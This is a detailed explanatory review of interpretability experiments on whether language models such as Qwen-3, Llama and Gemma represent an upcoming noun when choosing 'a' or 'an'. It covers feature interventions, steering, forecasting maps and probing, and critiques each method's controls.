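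The comparison for "a" has less data. Every model had a recall above 0.8 on the 353 "a" items, so each made at most about 70 errors, and the two smallest made none. Those two also never answered an "an" item correctly, so only the 4B, 8B and 14B models allow a comparison of correct and incorrect "an" items.

The share was small in all cases, but the noun can still matter to the choice, because most of the influence on the logit of " an" probably comes from features that signal the need for an article of either kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these features add 8 to the logits of both articles, that the model's default adds 1 to " a", and that the noun features add 1.5 to " an". The noun features then supply only 1.5 of the 9.5 added to " an", but without them " a" would have the higher logit.

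| | Logit of " a" | Logit of " an" | Logit difference | Article chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the noun features | 9 | 8 | −1 | " a" |
| With the noun features | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | " an" |

The noun features supply only about 16% of the logit of " an", but they decide the answer.

Tracing back from the logit difference d, instead of from the logits themselves, would avoid this problem, because anything that raises both articles' logits equally would cancel out. The library that Hanna and colleagues describe allows this. Tracing from d would give a better estimate of how much of the choice between "a" and "an" passes through the noun.

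### Why the middle-sized models fail

The 4B and 8B models choose "an" correctly only some of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models might not activate their noun features strongly enough, or that these features might not connect properly to the ones that promote the article. They investigated the first possibility by counting the noun features active on each "an" item.

| Model size | Recall on "an" items | Noun features when correct | Noun features when incorrect |
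|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 0 | no correct items | very few |
| 4B and 8B | rises with size, but not above 0.8 | many | notably fewer |
| 14B | above 0.8 | many | many, though slightly fewer |

In the middle-sized models, errors tend to occur when the representation of the noun is missing or weak. These models seem to have the same kind of mechanism as the 14B model but don't activate it reliably. Hanna and Ameisen call the models' circuits "nascent" for this reason.

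Models of different sizes are hard to compare because larger models have more layers, each with its own transcoder, so noun features could appear in more places. But the transcoders have the same number of features per layer in every model, so the small models' low counts don't come from smaller transcoders. The comparison between correct and incorrect items within the 4B and 8B models avoids both issues, since both sets of items run through the same layers.

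That comparison still involves different nouns. A common word such as "apple" may have more features devoted to it than a rare one, and it may also have followed "an" far more often in the training data. The model could then do better on common words largely because of this exposure, rather than because more noun features are active.

The 14B model's errors probably have a different cause. Its noun features are active on most of the items it gets wrong, so the weakness may lie in the connections from them to the article features, a possibility Hanna and Ameisen didn't examine. But the model made at most about 20 errors on the "an" items, too few to say much about what they have in common.

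## Switching the noun features off and up

Hanna and Ameisen tested the chain in the accountant graph by weakening and strengthening the noun features in Qwen-3 itself and measuring how the probability of the correct article changed.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a single internal representation causes it both to write a particular word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits that word (backward planning). In the accountant sentence, the noun comes two tokens after " is" and the lead-up is a single article, so this is the shortest plan their definition allows.

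Being able to predict the later word from the model's internal state meets neither condition. If a model always counts up by twos, an observer could predict that it will write 8 and 10 after 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model needs no plan to write them.

The second condition rules out cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" no matter what the capital was, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect that word.

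The definition follows earlier work on poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the features for "rabbit" changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The model wrote "habit" much more often, in phrases such as "a powerful habit".

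*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition but also requires the lead-up to make the planned word more likely. The right article easily meets this requirement, since "an" rules out every word that starts with a consonant sound.

The main interventions on noun features measure the article, so they test backward planning. They don't show whether zeroing "accountant" at " is" would also stop the model from writing "accountant" two tokens later. It might not, because the description of the job is still in the context and the model could compute the noun again after the article. The evidence for forward planning comes mostly from other tests, in which researchers strengthened a noun's representation and checked whether the noun appeared.

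### Zeroing the features and multiplying them by five

For each Qwen-3 model, Hanna and Ameisen divided the descriptions into those where the model chose the right article and those where it didn't. They set the noun features at the article position to zero in the first group and multiplied the noun features by five in the second.

They did this without replacing the model's MLPs. They calculated how much the transcoder's output would change and added that change to the output of the real MLP:

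$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

Here z holds the normal activations of the features and z′ the altered ones. The rest of the model then runs as usual. For a feature with activation a and output weights w, setting a to zero subtracts a·w from the residual stream, while multiplying a by five adds 4a·w. The second change is four times as large as the first, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

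Zeroing the features on successful items tests whether they are necessary for producing the right article, and boosting them on failed items tests whether a stronger signal for the noun would be enough.

On items that needed "an", zeroing the noun features lowered the probability of " an", and multiplying them by five raised it drastically, with slightly larger gains in larger models. On items that needed "a", neither intervention changed the probability much.

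The interventions also worked in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening the active features made the right article more likely, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's explanation that these models often fail because their noun features are missing or too weak.

As a control, the researchers repeated both interventions on an equal number of other features, chosen at random from those active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally made the right article less likely, and multiplying them by five didn't help. So disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the gain on "an" items.

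The random features are a fairly weak control, though, because many features active at " is" probably have little to do with the next word. A stronger control would use features that affect the logits as much as the noun features do but represent something else.

A more important doubt is that the selection rule could count a feature for the general topic of accounting as a noun feature, since the passages where it fires most strongly would often mention accountants. Zeroing it would remove a topic cue as well as a noun, and on the surface-cue account a topic cue is what leads the model to write " an".

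An experimenter could tell these explanations apart using two nouns that share a topic but take different articles, such as "accountant" and "bookkeeper". The experimenter would turn down the features specific to "accountant", turn up those specific to "bookkeeper" and leave the shared ones alone. The model should then switch to " a" if the noun-first account is right, and keep " an" if only the topic matters. Hanna and Ameisen swapped features in this way for Chinese measure words, but in their a/an experiments they only weakened or strengthened the features for the expected noun.

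### Why the "a" items hardly change

The model defaults to " a" when it has no noun, so losing the noun matters only when the right answer is " an". This explains much of the difference between the two articles.

The noun features may still affect "a" items. As an invented example, suppose the model's default logit difference d is −4 and the noun features always move d by 5 towards the article the noun needs. If we count only the two articles, the probabilities are as follows.

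| Coming noun | d with noun features | d after zeroing | Right article, with noun features | Right article, after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "accountant" | 1 | −4 | 73% | 2% |
| "biologist" | −9 | −4 | 99.99% | 98% |

The noun features contribute equally in both rows, but zeroing them lowers the probability by 71 percentage points in the first row and only about 2 in the second. When the model is already almost certain, even a large change in d barely affects the probability. Hanna and Ameisen's zeroing result on "a" items can't distinguish noun features that do nothing from noun features whose contribution is redundant, because they report the change in the probability of the right article instead of the change in d.

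Multiplying the features by five is more informative, because the model had got these items wrong and the probability of " a" had room to rise. If the features for consonant-initial nouns promoted " a", boosting them should have raised that probability. It had almost no effect, which suggests that they do little to promote " a".

Training plausibly explains this. A model that gives " a" a 98% probability by default has a loss of only about 0.02 when " a" is correct, so linking each consonant-initial noun to " a" would reduce its loss very little. Linking vowel-initial nouns to " an" would reduce it much more.

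The evidence from boosting is thin, however. The models rarely made mistakes on "a" items, and some of the mistakes may have come from representing a different noun, such as "attorney" where the test set expects "lawyer". The features for "lawyer" may then be inactive, so multiplying their activations by five would have no effect.

### Whether "accountant" merely resembles "an"

The interventions could also have worked if the output weights of an "accountant" feature lined up with the vector for " an", much as those of neuron 892 do in GPT-2 Large. The feature would then affect the choice of article directly, without a separate step from noun to article.

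To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but froze the model's other features at their normal values. A boosted "accountant" feature could then add to the score of " an" directly, but it couldn't activate a later feature that promotes " an". If the resemblance explanation were right, freezing the other features should have made little difference.

With this change, zeroing the noun features did less harm than before, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the noun features affect the article's score both directly and through later features, such as the ones they label *say "a/an"*.

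The boosting half of this test probably understates the direct effect on the choice between the articles, because the noun features also promote the noun itself, and a higher score for " accountant" takes probability away from both articles. Suppose the logits are 9 for " a", 8.5 for " an" and 4 for " accountant", and that no other token matters. The probability of " an" is then 38%. If boosting the noun features directly raises " an" to 9 and " accountant" to 11, the probability of " an" falls to 11%, even though d rises from −0.5 to 0. The published measure would count this intervention as harmful, although it moved the choice between the articles towards " an".

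The zeroing half of the experiment supports the same conclusion and largely avoids this problem, because lowering the score of a noun that was unlikely to come next frees up little probability. When the later features were free to respond, boosting did raise the probability of " an", despite any competition from the noun. Direct effects alone can't account for these results, which is a strong reply to the resemblance explanation.

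The freezing experiment leaves open whether the later features respond to a property the nouns share or to each noun separately, because freezing blocks both routes. Freezing could also block noun features that the selection rule missed, and some of these might promote " an" directly. However, they would have to account for a large part of the effect for the resemblance explanation to hold.

### Boosting nouns in stories

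If the noun features promote the article by themselves, they should do so in other text too. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models openings from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and boosted noun features from the a/an task while the models continued the text. They checked whether the noun appeared and whether "a" or "an" came before it.

The noun often appeared, which is evidence that these features can cause the model to write the word they represent. But it rarely appeared with an indefinite article, which Hanna and Ameisen take as further evidence that the noun features don't directly promote the article.

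The result is harder to interpret than the freezing test. Nouns in stories are often plural or follow "the", "her" or "his", so even a model that prepared perfectly for the noun would often write it without "a" or "an". A useful comparison would be how often the same nouns follow "a" or "an" when the models write stories normally.

The test also left the later features free to respond, so if the noun features activate the *say "a/an"* features in the accountant prompt, one might expect them to do so in a story as well. Perhaps the later features need two signals, one for the noun and one showing that an article is due, like the AND gate in Heimersheim and Nanda's explanation. The noun would then select between the articles without making the model write one. In the accountant prompt, "Someone who handles financial records is" supplies the second signal, which is usually missing at a random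 point in a story.

A related experiment roughly measures how often models prepare for a boosted word in prose. Hanna and Ameisen took features that promote words such as "night" and "dream" from graphs for rhyming couplets and boosted them to between three and seven times their original activation. Sometimes the model changed the preceding words to fit the boosted one. A story in which a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" became one in which she "saw a cat in the night", and boosting "dream" produced phrases like "a recurring dream".

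The researchers counted an output as a full success only if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point and had a lead-up that suited the word. Claude judged the coherence, and the researchers checked by hand whether the lead-up suited the word in a sample of the outputs. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three requirements only about 10% of the time. Boosting a feature too strongly often made the model write the word where it didn't fit, or write nothing else, so some of the failures may come from the method.

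### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

On the stored-phrase account, the features that look like a plan for the noun would really belong to the whole phrase "an accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen's reply relies on their verb task. They generated 360 short problems such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", using ten animals and pairs of numbers from 1 to 9. The model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. Only the answer 1 takes "is". If every pair appears with every animal, 80 of the 360 problems have that answer.

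The results resemble those for the articles. All the models got "are" right, but the models below 8B mostly failed on "is", while those from 8B upwards got it right every time. The graphs contained features for the number 1 that activated features promoting "is". Zeroing the number features generally made the right verb less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. Both changes had an effect only when the answer was 1.

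Freezing the other features again weakened the interventions' effects, but less than in the article task. So the number features may do more to promote the verb directly than the noun features do to promote the article.

Qwen-3 probably hasn't memorised "is 1" as a single word, so the verb task shows that it can use a later answer to choose an earlier word. But this is only a moderately strong answer to the objection about articles. The model needs only one link, from the number 1 to "is", to solve every "is" problem. To choose "an", it needs a link from each of 105 nouns, or a rule that covers them all, and it might still have stored the most common of those nouns together with their articles.

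The story test is stronger evidence against stored phrases than Hanna and Ameisen suggest. If a feature stood for the whole phrase "an accountant", boosting it should tend to produce the whole phrase. Instead, the models often wrote the noun without an article. The features also fire on the noun in ordinary text, and it would be simple to check whether they fire as strongly on "the accountant" and "accountants" as on "an accountant".

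Kim and Lee's experiment with invented nouns addresses the objection more directly, because no model can have stored a phrase that contains one. However, the prompt included those nouns, and the models were smaller ones from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families. The experiment shows that models can choose an article without a stored phrase, but not that Qwen-3 does so for "accountant".

### Forcing the wrong article

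When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30–40% of cases. This happened both with nouns that take "a" and with nouns that take "an". The result is another problem for the stored-phrase account.

They suggest that the model sometimes plans for the noun so strongly that it writes it even after a conflicting article. But the model could also have worked out the noun only after receiving the article.

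The same test on the verb task gives a reason not to treat persistence as a sign of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number almost every time, even though they can't choose "is" correctly. The 14B and 32B models, which always do, were much less accurate after the wrong verb. When the answer was greater than 1 but they were given "is", they tended to write "1".

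A model can therefore keep the right answer simply because grammar has little effect on its predictions, while a model that is better at making words agree may change its answer to fit the word it has been given. The 30–40% figure probably reflects both how strongly the model favors the noun and how weakly grammar constrains its output, and the test can't separate the two.

### Steering the answer in 23 models

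Maar and colleagues tested the link between noun and article without using transcoders. They studied 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each question led to one of 20 common nouns, half of which start with a vowel sound. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart".

For each pair, they recorded the model's internal state near the end of 13 questions about each noun. For "eye" and "heart", for example, they subtracted the average state for "eye" questions from the average for "heart" questions and multiplied the result by 1.5. Adding this steering vector to the residual stream at one token near the end of a new "eye" question should push the model towards "heart".

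It did so in all 23 models, though on questions with a clear answer the new noun appeared less often than it did on questions where it was the expected answer. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer. It also changed the articles, making "a" more common and "an" less common when the researchers steered towards a noun starting with a consonant, and the reverse for a noun starting with a vowel.

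This design has two advantages over zeroing. It replaces one noun with another, so a change from " an" to " a" needn't mean that the model lost the noun and fell back on its default. Steering towards a vowel-initial noun even works against that default. The researchers also changed only one token, before the model began its answer, so the noun's later appearance is good evidence of planning.

But a steering vector is less specific than a noun feature, because it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions. That may include information about the article itself. If so, steering could change the article first, and the article could then make one noun more likely than the other. The published measure also counts "a" or "an" anywhere in the answer, so some of the counted articles may belong to other nouns.

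Maar and colleagues checked for this kind of effect in a small verb experiment with Gemma3 27B. The model answered questions such as how many keys are left when someone starts with 7 and loses 4. On this question, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed number in this case.

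Steering was less effective across all the test questions whose answer was 3, producing "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" only 9.0% of the time. There were ten such questions, so if the one about the keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all of the changed verbs. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" 52.8% of the time but never changed the answer to 3. That looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a new plan, and Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

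The same control would be useful for the articles. If steering from "eye" to "heart" made the model answer "a heart" much more often than supplying "a" did, the article couldn't be the only cause of the change in noun.

They looked more closely at how the answer influences the article and found that one late attention head seemed particularly important, and that the last MLPs then drove the final prediction. The order is similar in GPT-2 Large, where attention in layer 26 appears to bring in information about the fruit and an MLP neuron in layer 31 promotes " an".

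### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The Spanish version of the task was much less successful. It has 411 nouns, of which 223 take "el" and 188 take "la", each with a description such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the marine animal with eight tentacles is), which calls for "el pulpo". Neither zeroing nor boosting the noun features had much effect on the article.

Hanna and Ameisen searched for noun features in both Spanish and English but still found far fewer than in the English task. They think the shortage is the main reason the interventions failed. Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish to represent the noun reliably in advance.

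This is consistent with their account of English, since the models do poorly where noun features are scarce. But it doesn't positively support that account, because an intervention can't show much when there are few features to change.

The experiment with Chinese measure words used a better intervention but only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen turned down the features for the noun that belonged in one sentence and turned up the features for a noun from another. If the noun determines the measure word, the model should switch to the measure word that goes with the new noun.

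The success rate generally rose with model size, from about 20% to 52.2%. The higher figure matches 47 of the 90 possible pairings of one sentence with another. Each sentence appears in many pairings, so the 90 results aren't independent, and a few unusual nouns could change the rate considerably. Even so, general disruption wouldn't easily explain a switch to one particular measure word about half the time, since Chinese has many measure words.

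When the researchers froze the other features, the effect was about half as large, so something later in the model must be turning the noun into a measure word, even if the transcoders don't capture it. This helps explain why the graphs often lacked a feature for the particular measure word.

The remaining half is a larger direct effect than in the English article task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, as "cup" is to a drink. A noun feature could then promote the right measure word by resemblance, while other features indicate only that a measure word should come next. So resemblance, which does not explain the "an" in "an accountant", may partly explain the choice of measure word in Chinese.

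The same Qwen-3 models showed little backward planning in rhyming couplets. Boosting the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the altered second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original second line did. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, likewise found information about the coming rhyme in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

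## Reading the coming word and its first sound from the model's state

Weakening the noun features made Qwen-3 less likely to write " an", but this didn't show whether the model has memorised an article for each noun or uses a property that all vowel-initial words share. Kim and Lee looked for such a property in the instruction-trained versions of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. They found one in the vectors that represent tokens and showed that changing it changes which article the model writes. They then looked for it in the models' internal states just before the article.

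### A direction for the first sound

Like GPT-2, these three models use a single vector per token for both input and output. Kim and Lee wanted to know whether these vectors distinguish words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound.

The researchers labeled the words using article counts from Wikipedia rather than a pronouncing dictionary. They scanned up to 500,000 pages and counted how often each token came straight after "a" or "an". They kept a token if it appeared at least 30 times in that position and followed the same article at least 95% of the time. They labeled it vowel-initial if that article was "an" and consonant-initial if it was "a".

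A classifier trained on all these tokens could do well just by learning which letters are vowels. Kim and Lee therefore trained it only on tokens whose spelling and label agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They kept the exceptions, such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "university", for the final test. For a token with vector e, the classifier computes

$$P(\text{vowel-initial}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \mathbf{e} + b)}}$$

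where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the vector e is in bold to distinguish it from the number e. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction, u. The dot product of u with a token's vector measures how far the token lies towards the vowel-initial side.

| Model | Training tokens | Accuracy on ordinary tokens (cross-validation) | Exceptions classified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
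| Llama | 8,934 | 99.89% | 41 of 41 | none |
| Qwen | 8,915 | 99.85% | 39 of 41 | "heir", "honors" |
| Gemma | 9,873 | 99.93% | 49 of 50 | "hei" |

Spelling can't explain these results, because a rule based on the first letter would get every exception wrong. Llama's classifier grouped "hour" with "apple" even though none of the words in its training set that start with a vowel sound began with the letter "h". Gemma's one error, "hei", is probably the first piece of a word such as "heiress".

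Whether the direction represents sound is less clear. The labels came from the use of "a" and "an" in Wikipedia text, so u could just as well represent "usually follows 'an'". Such a direction could also plausibly develop without any knowledge of pronunciation. After writing " an", a model has to raise the scores of thousands of vowel-initial tokens. If their vectors share a component, adding a single vector to the residual stream raises them all. Neurons like the six that Shilov and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, which promote vowel-initial words after "an", could work this way.

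Kim and Lee also tested whether the information lies in this one direction or is spread over several. They removed the component along u from every token's vector and trained a second classifier on what was left:

$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e} \cdot u)\,u$$

Accuracy on ordinary tokens fell to 41% for Llama, 38% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Kim and Lee estimated chance accuracy at 57–61% by shuffling the labels 200 times, so the second classifier did worse than chance. Chance is above 50% because consonant-initial tokens outnumber vowel-initial ones by about four to one. The below-chance result is probably because Kim and Lee fitted u to all the tokens, including those the second classifier later had to predict. Removing u can then leave a slight pattern in one part of the data that is reversed in the rest.

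A small neural network, which can find patterns that a linear classifier misses, did no better. After the removal, its accuracy on the exceptions (averaged over the two classes, so that chance is 50%) fell from 98–100% to 49–54%. The direction was also stable when Kim and Lee refitted it on 200 resampled training sets. In every model, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original.

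### Changing one number in an invented noun

Finding the direction doesn't show that the models use it to choose an article, so Kim and Lee built their version of the wug test. They drew 500 random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real words' vectors. They then removed each vector's component along u and added back an amount α of their choice:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z \cdot u)\,u + \alpha u$$

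Each result served as the vector for an otherwise unused token. Removing u had left the second classifier with no useful information, so the rest of the vector should carry no information about the article, and only α could influence the choice.

The invented nouns also had to resemble words in general without closely matching any particular one. In Llama, their distance from the average word was 1.11, the same as for real words. But their cosine similarity to the nearest existing token averaged only 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words.

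The prompt contained a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [invented noun]" and the start of its English translation, "I saw". Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the Chinese sentence didn't indicate which one to use. Kim and Lee tried 30 values of α, from somewhat below the average for consonant-initial words to somewhat above the average for vowel-initial ones.

The top prediction was " a" for almost all 500 nouns at the consonant average and " an" for most of them at the vowel average. Other tokens rarely came first at either point. The preference for " a" at the consonant average was stronger than the preference for " an" at the vowel average, consistent with the models' usual default to " a".

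This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need a stored article or phrase for each noun. Kim and Lee didn't report what happens when they change a noun along another direction, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to move the choice so regularly from one article to the other. However, the noun is already in the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the model anticipates a noun that hasn't appeared yet.

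### Article choice without knowledge of sounds

Kim and Lee used the same invented nouns to test whether the direction also affects the models' answers to questions about pronunciation. They put each noun after "the" and asked a yes-or-no question. One version asked whether the noun begins with a vowel sound, and the other whether it begins with a consonant sound. Changing α had a much weaker and less consistent effect on the answers than on the choice of article, and the answers didn't move steadily in the expected direction.

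They attribute the two abilities to different evidence in the training text. A model can learn which article to use from the articles that come before each word, but it has to learn to talk about sounds from passages that describe pronunciation. This fits the possibility that u represents "takes 'an'" more than it represents a sound. Models this small may also be unable to answer the question about any word. Asking about "hour" and "apple" would help settle this.

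The shared direction also appears in other languages. In Korean, the particle that marks an object depends on whether the word before it ends in a consonant. Kim and Lee found a direction for this in a Korean model's token vectors, and changing it in invented words switched the particle. Similar tests worked for Turkish, Italian and French.

### Future Lens

In the accountant sentence, the prompt doesn't contain the noun. If the model uses the noun's first sound to choose the article, it must have some representation of the noun at the article position. To look for one, Kim and Lee adapted a method that other researchers had developed on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

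In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested how much the internal state at a single token reveals about tokens further ahead. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with " New" and then " York". They wanted to know whether the state at "in" already contains " York", even though the model only has to predict " New" at that point.

In one method, the researchers trained a linear map from the state at "in" to the final state one position later, where the model predicts " York". In another, they transplanted the state into an unrelated prompt, such as a request for more information about something, and checked whether the model then wrote "New York". The most successful method was to transplant the state into a prompt made of ten artificial vectors, which the researchers had tuned to bring out whatever the state contained about later tokens.

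The tuned prompt correctly identified GPT-J's prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. The tuned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. Their tuned prompt also received the token in between, so it already had " New" when it had to produce " York". Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its prediction, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

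### Forecasting the noun before the article

Kim and Lee used the linear version. Their map takes the state h at the article position, after a given layer, and forecasts the model's final state one position later, when the article is already in the text:

$$F(h) = Wh + b$$

The model's usual output step can then convert the forecast state into token probabilities. In the accountant sentence, the map would take the state at " is" and estimate what the model will predict after " an". Unlike the tuned prompt, the map doesn't receive the article.

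Kim and Lee trained a separate map for each layer, adjusting W and b until the forecast probabilities came as close as possible to the model's real ones. Each example was a pair of consecutive Wikipedia sentences with "a" or "an" in the second. For each model, they trained on 90,000 examples and tested on another 10,000. They kept an example only if the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the word after it.

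In the late layers, the forecast's top five included the word that actually followed the article in about 90% of cases. For comparison, Kim and Lee trained maps to forecast what follows a randomly chosen token instead of an article, and these did much worse. They repeated the experiment on the far larger Llama-3.3-70B, where the forecast reached 81.8% for articles and 45.1% for random tokens in the final layer.

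The 90% applies only to words that the model can predict once it has the article. In ordinary text, too many words could often follow "a" for anyone to predict the next one that well. A top-five score is also a lenient test, because the five guesses could include both "accountant" and "bookkeeper", which would leave the choice of article undecided.

The forecasts could also be better before articles than before random tokens even if the model did nothing special there. An article adds very little information about the word that follows, so the model could predict the noun almost as well one token before " an" as at " an" itself. Other tokens add much more. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, "atomic" comes before "particles", and without "atomic" there is much less evidence that "particles" is coming.

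The map itself might also supply some of the information it appears to read from the state. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the full input constrains everything that happens later in the model, and asks researchers to measure how much they could reconstruct from the input alone. In the accountant sentence, the state at " is" may contain little more than "financial" and "records", and the map may have learned that these words go with "accountant". The researchers would then read "accountant" from a state in which the model had not represented it. Training the same kind of map on the earliest layers, or on a simple summary of the words in the prompt, would give a baseline for judging the results from the late layers.

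### Changing the forecast's first sound

Kim and Lee read out the predicted noun and then changed only the component that corresponds to its first sound, rather than replacing the whole noun with another.

They had required W to be orthogonal, meaning that it can rotate or reflect a vector but can't stretch it. Its transpose then reverses the operation. The direction u belongs to the space where the model scores the coming word, and the transpose carries it back to the article position:

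$$s = W^{\top} u$$

They measured the average component along s in states that come before " a" and in states that come before " an". To steer the model, they replaced a state's own component with the average μ for the opposite article and left the rest of the state unchanged:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot s)\,s + \mu s$$

For example, suppose the average component is 2 before " a" and 6 before " an". If a state that leads to " an" has a component of 6.5, the experimenter changes it to 2 and lets the model continue.

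Kim and Lee did this for 1,000 cases where the model would have written " a" and 1,000 where it would have written " an". At the best layers, the top prediction switched to the other article in roughly 84–90% of cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 78 of 80, it switched from " an" to " a" in 92.5% of cases and from " a" to " an" in 79.7%.

Steering had smaller effects in French and Italian than in English. In French, where "le" and "la" become "l'" before a vowel sound, it switched the form in 74.9% of cases. In Italian, where the choice is between "un" and "uno", it did so in 66.3%. The forecasts were still as accurate as in English, with the right word in the top five 94.8% of the time in French and 91.4% in Italian.

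Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the coming word and use its first sound to choose the article. But their steering result also has a simpler explanation. By the late layers, the state already favours one of the articles, and training would push the map to use this. Only words that start with a vowel sound are likely after " an", so the map can improve its forecasts by raising the scores of all those words when the state favours " an".

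Carrying u back through such a map would give a direction that mostly stands for " an" over " a". Changing the state along it would flip the article directly, even if the model had never represented a noun. The steering works only in the last few layers, after the forecast has become accurate. That timing fits this explanation, but it also fits Kim and Lee's account, in which the model works out the noun first and then uses it.

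They don't report a control that separates the two. One informative control would be to steer along the straight line between the average states before " a" and " an", which requires no forecast. If that flipped just as many articles, the forecast noun would add nothing to the explanation. One could also measure how closely s lines up with the difference between the vectors for " an" and " a". Steering along a random direction wouldn't help much, because the two average states would hardly differ along it and the replacement would change almost nothing.

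An experimenter could also use the map in reverse to test the effect of a whole noun. They could subtract the vector for "accountant" from the vector for "bookkeeper", map the difference back into the model's state space, and add it to the state in a layer where neither article is yet more likely. If the model then wrote " a" instead of " an", the noun would probably have caused the change.

Kim and Lee acknowledge part of the problem, saying that they inferred their mechanism from an auxiliary map and did not identify the computations the model performs. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the link from a noun's vector to its article than for the claim that the model anticipates the noun.

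### Readable information can go unused

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows only that the state contains the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could read a property from models' representations with high accuracy even when the artificial task didn't require that property.

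Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by removing it and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes, a method known as amnesic probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that in the original amnesic probing experiments, how easily a probe could read a property didn't reliably predict how much the model depended on it. The removal has to be complete, because the model may use any information that remains, and selective, because losing other information could itself change the behaviour.

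In a case close to the question about articles, Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a story from the model's state before it began to write, and took the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment and then tested whether the model used the information the probes had found.

They took the first sentences of 1,000 short stories and asked each model to continue each with one sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories, usually 600 or more, in which the model chose one of its four most common animals. They then trained a probe to predict the animal from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

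The probes were scored with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for an animal that are correct and the share of that animal's stories that the probe identifies. A perfect probe scores 1. In Llama-3 8B, the score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. It was close to 0.6 in Qwen-3 8B and 32B and below 0.5 in the other Qwen-3 models. So in some models, probes could often predict the coming animal.

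To test whether the models relied on this, Hanna and Ameisen paired prompts that led to different animals. They replaced the state at the last token of one prompt with the state from the other, in every layer at once. If the model had already chosen an animal by that token, the swap should have made it introduce the other prompt's animal. This happened in less than 10% of cases, and in most cases the model kept the original animal.

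The probes may have succeeded because the first sentence often suggests an animal. A story that opens at a pond is more likely to introduce a duck than a cat, so a probe that can read "pond" from the model's state can make a good guess, even if the model hasn't predicted the animal before it starts writing.

However, the patch replaced only the last token's state, so the model could still look back at the original first sentence and choose its animal from there. If the model stored the animal in several places, replacing one copy would not remove the others. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this, and also note that the patch worked somewhat better in Llama-3 8B than in the other models. But they have a second reason to doubt that the models planned: the words before the animal were generic, as in "a small, curious fox", and would have suited almost any animal.

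The same gap appears in the rhyming couplets that Ma and Rui studied. Replacing the state at the line boundary redirected the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but at most 7% of the time in every other model, even where a probe could read the rhyme there.

The model can still choose the animal after the animal prompt ends, because the animal comes several words into the new sentence. But when the article is the next token, a noun that researchers can read from the last token's state could influence the choice between "a" and "an".

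For the same reason, Hanna and Ameisen's patch would be useless in the accountant sentence. It replaces everything the model could use to choose an article, so the article would always change to match the other prompt. The experimenter has to change only the noun in the model's state. Maar and colleagues came closer to this when they steered models from one answer noun to another.
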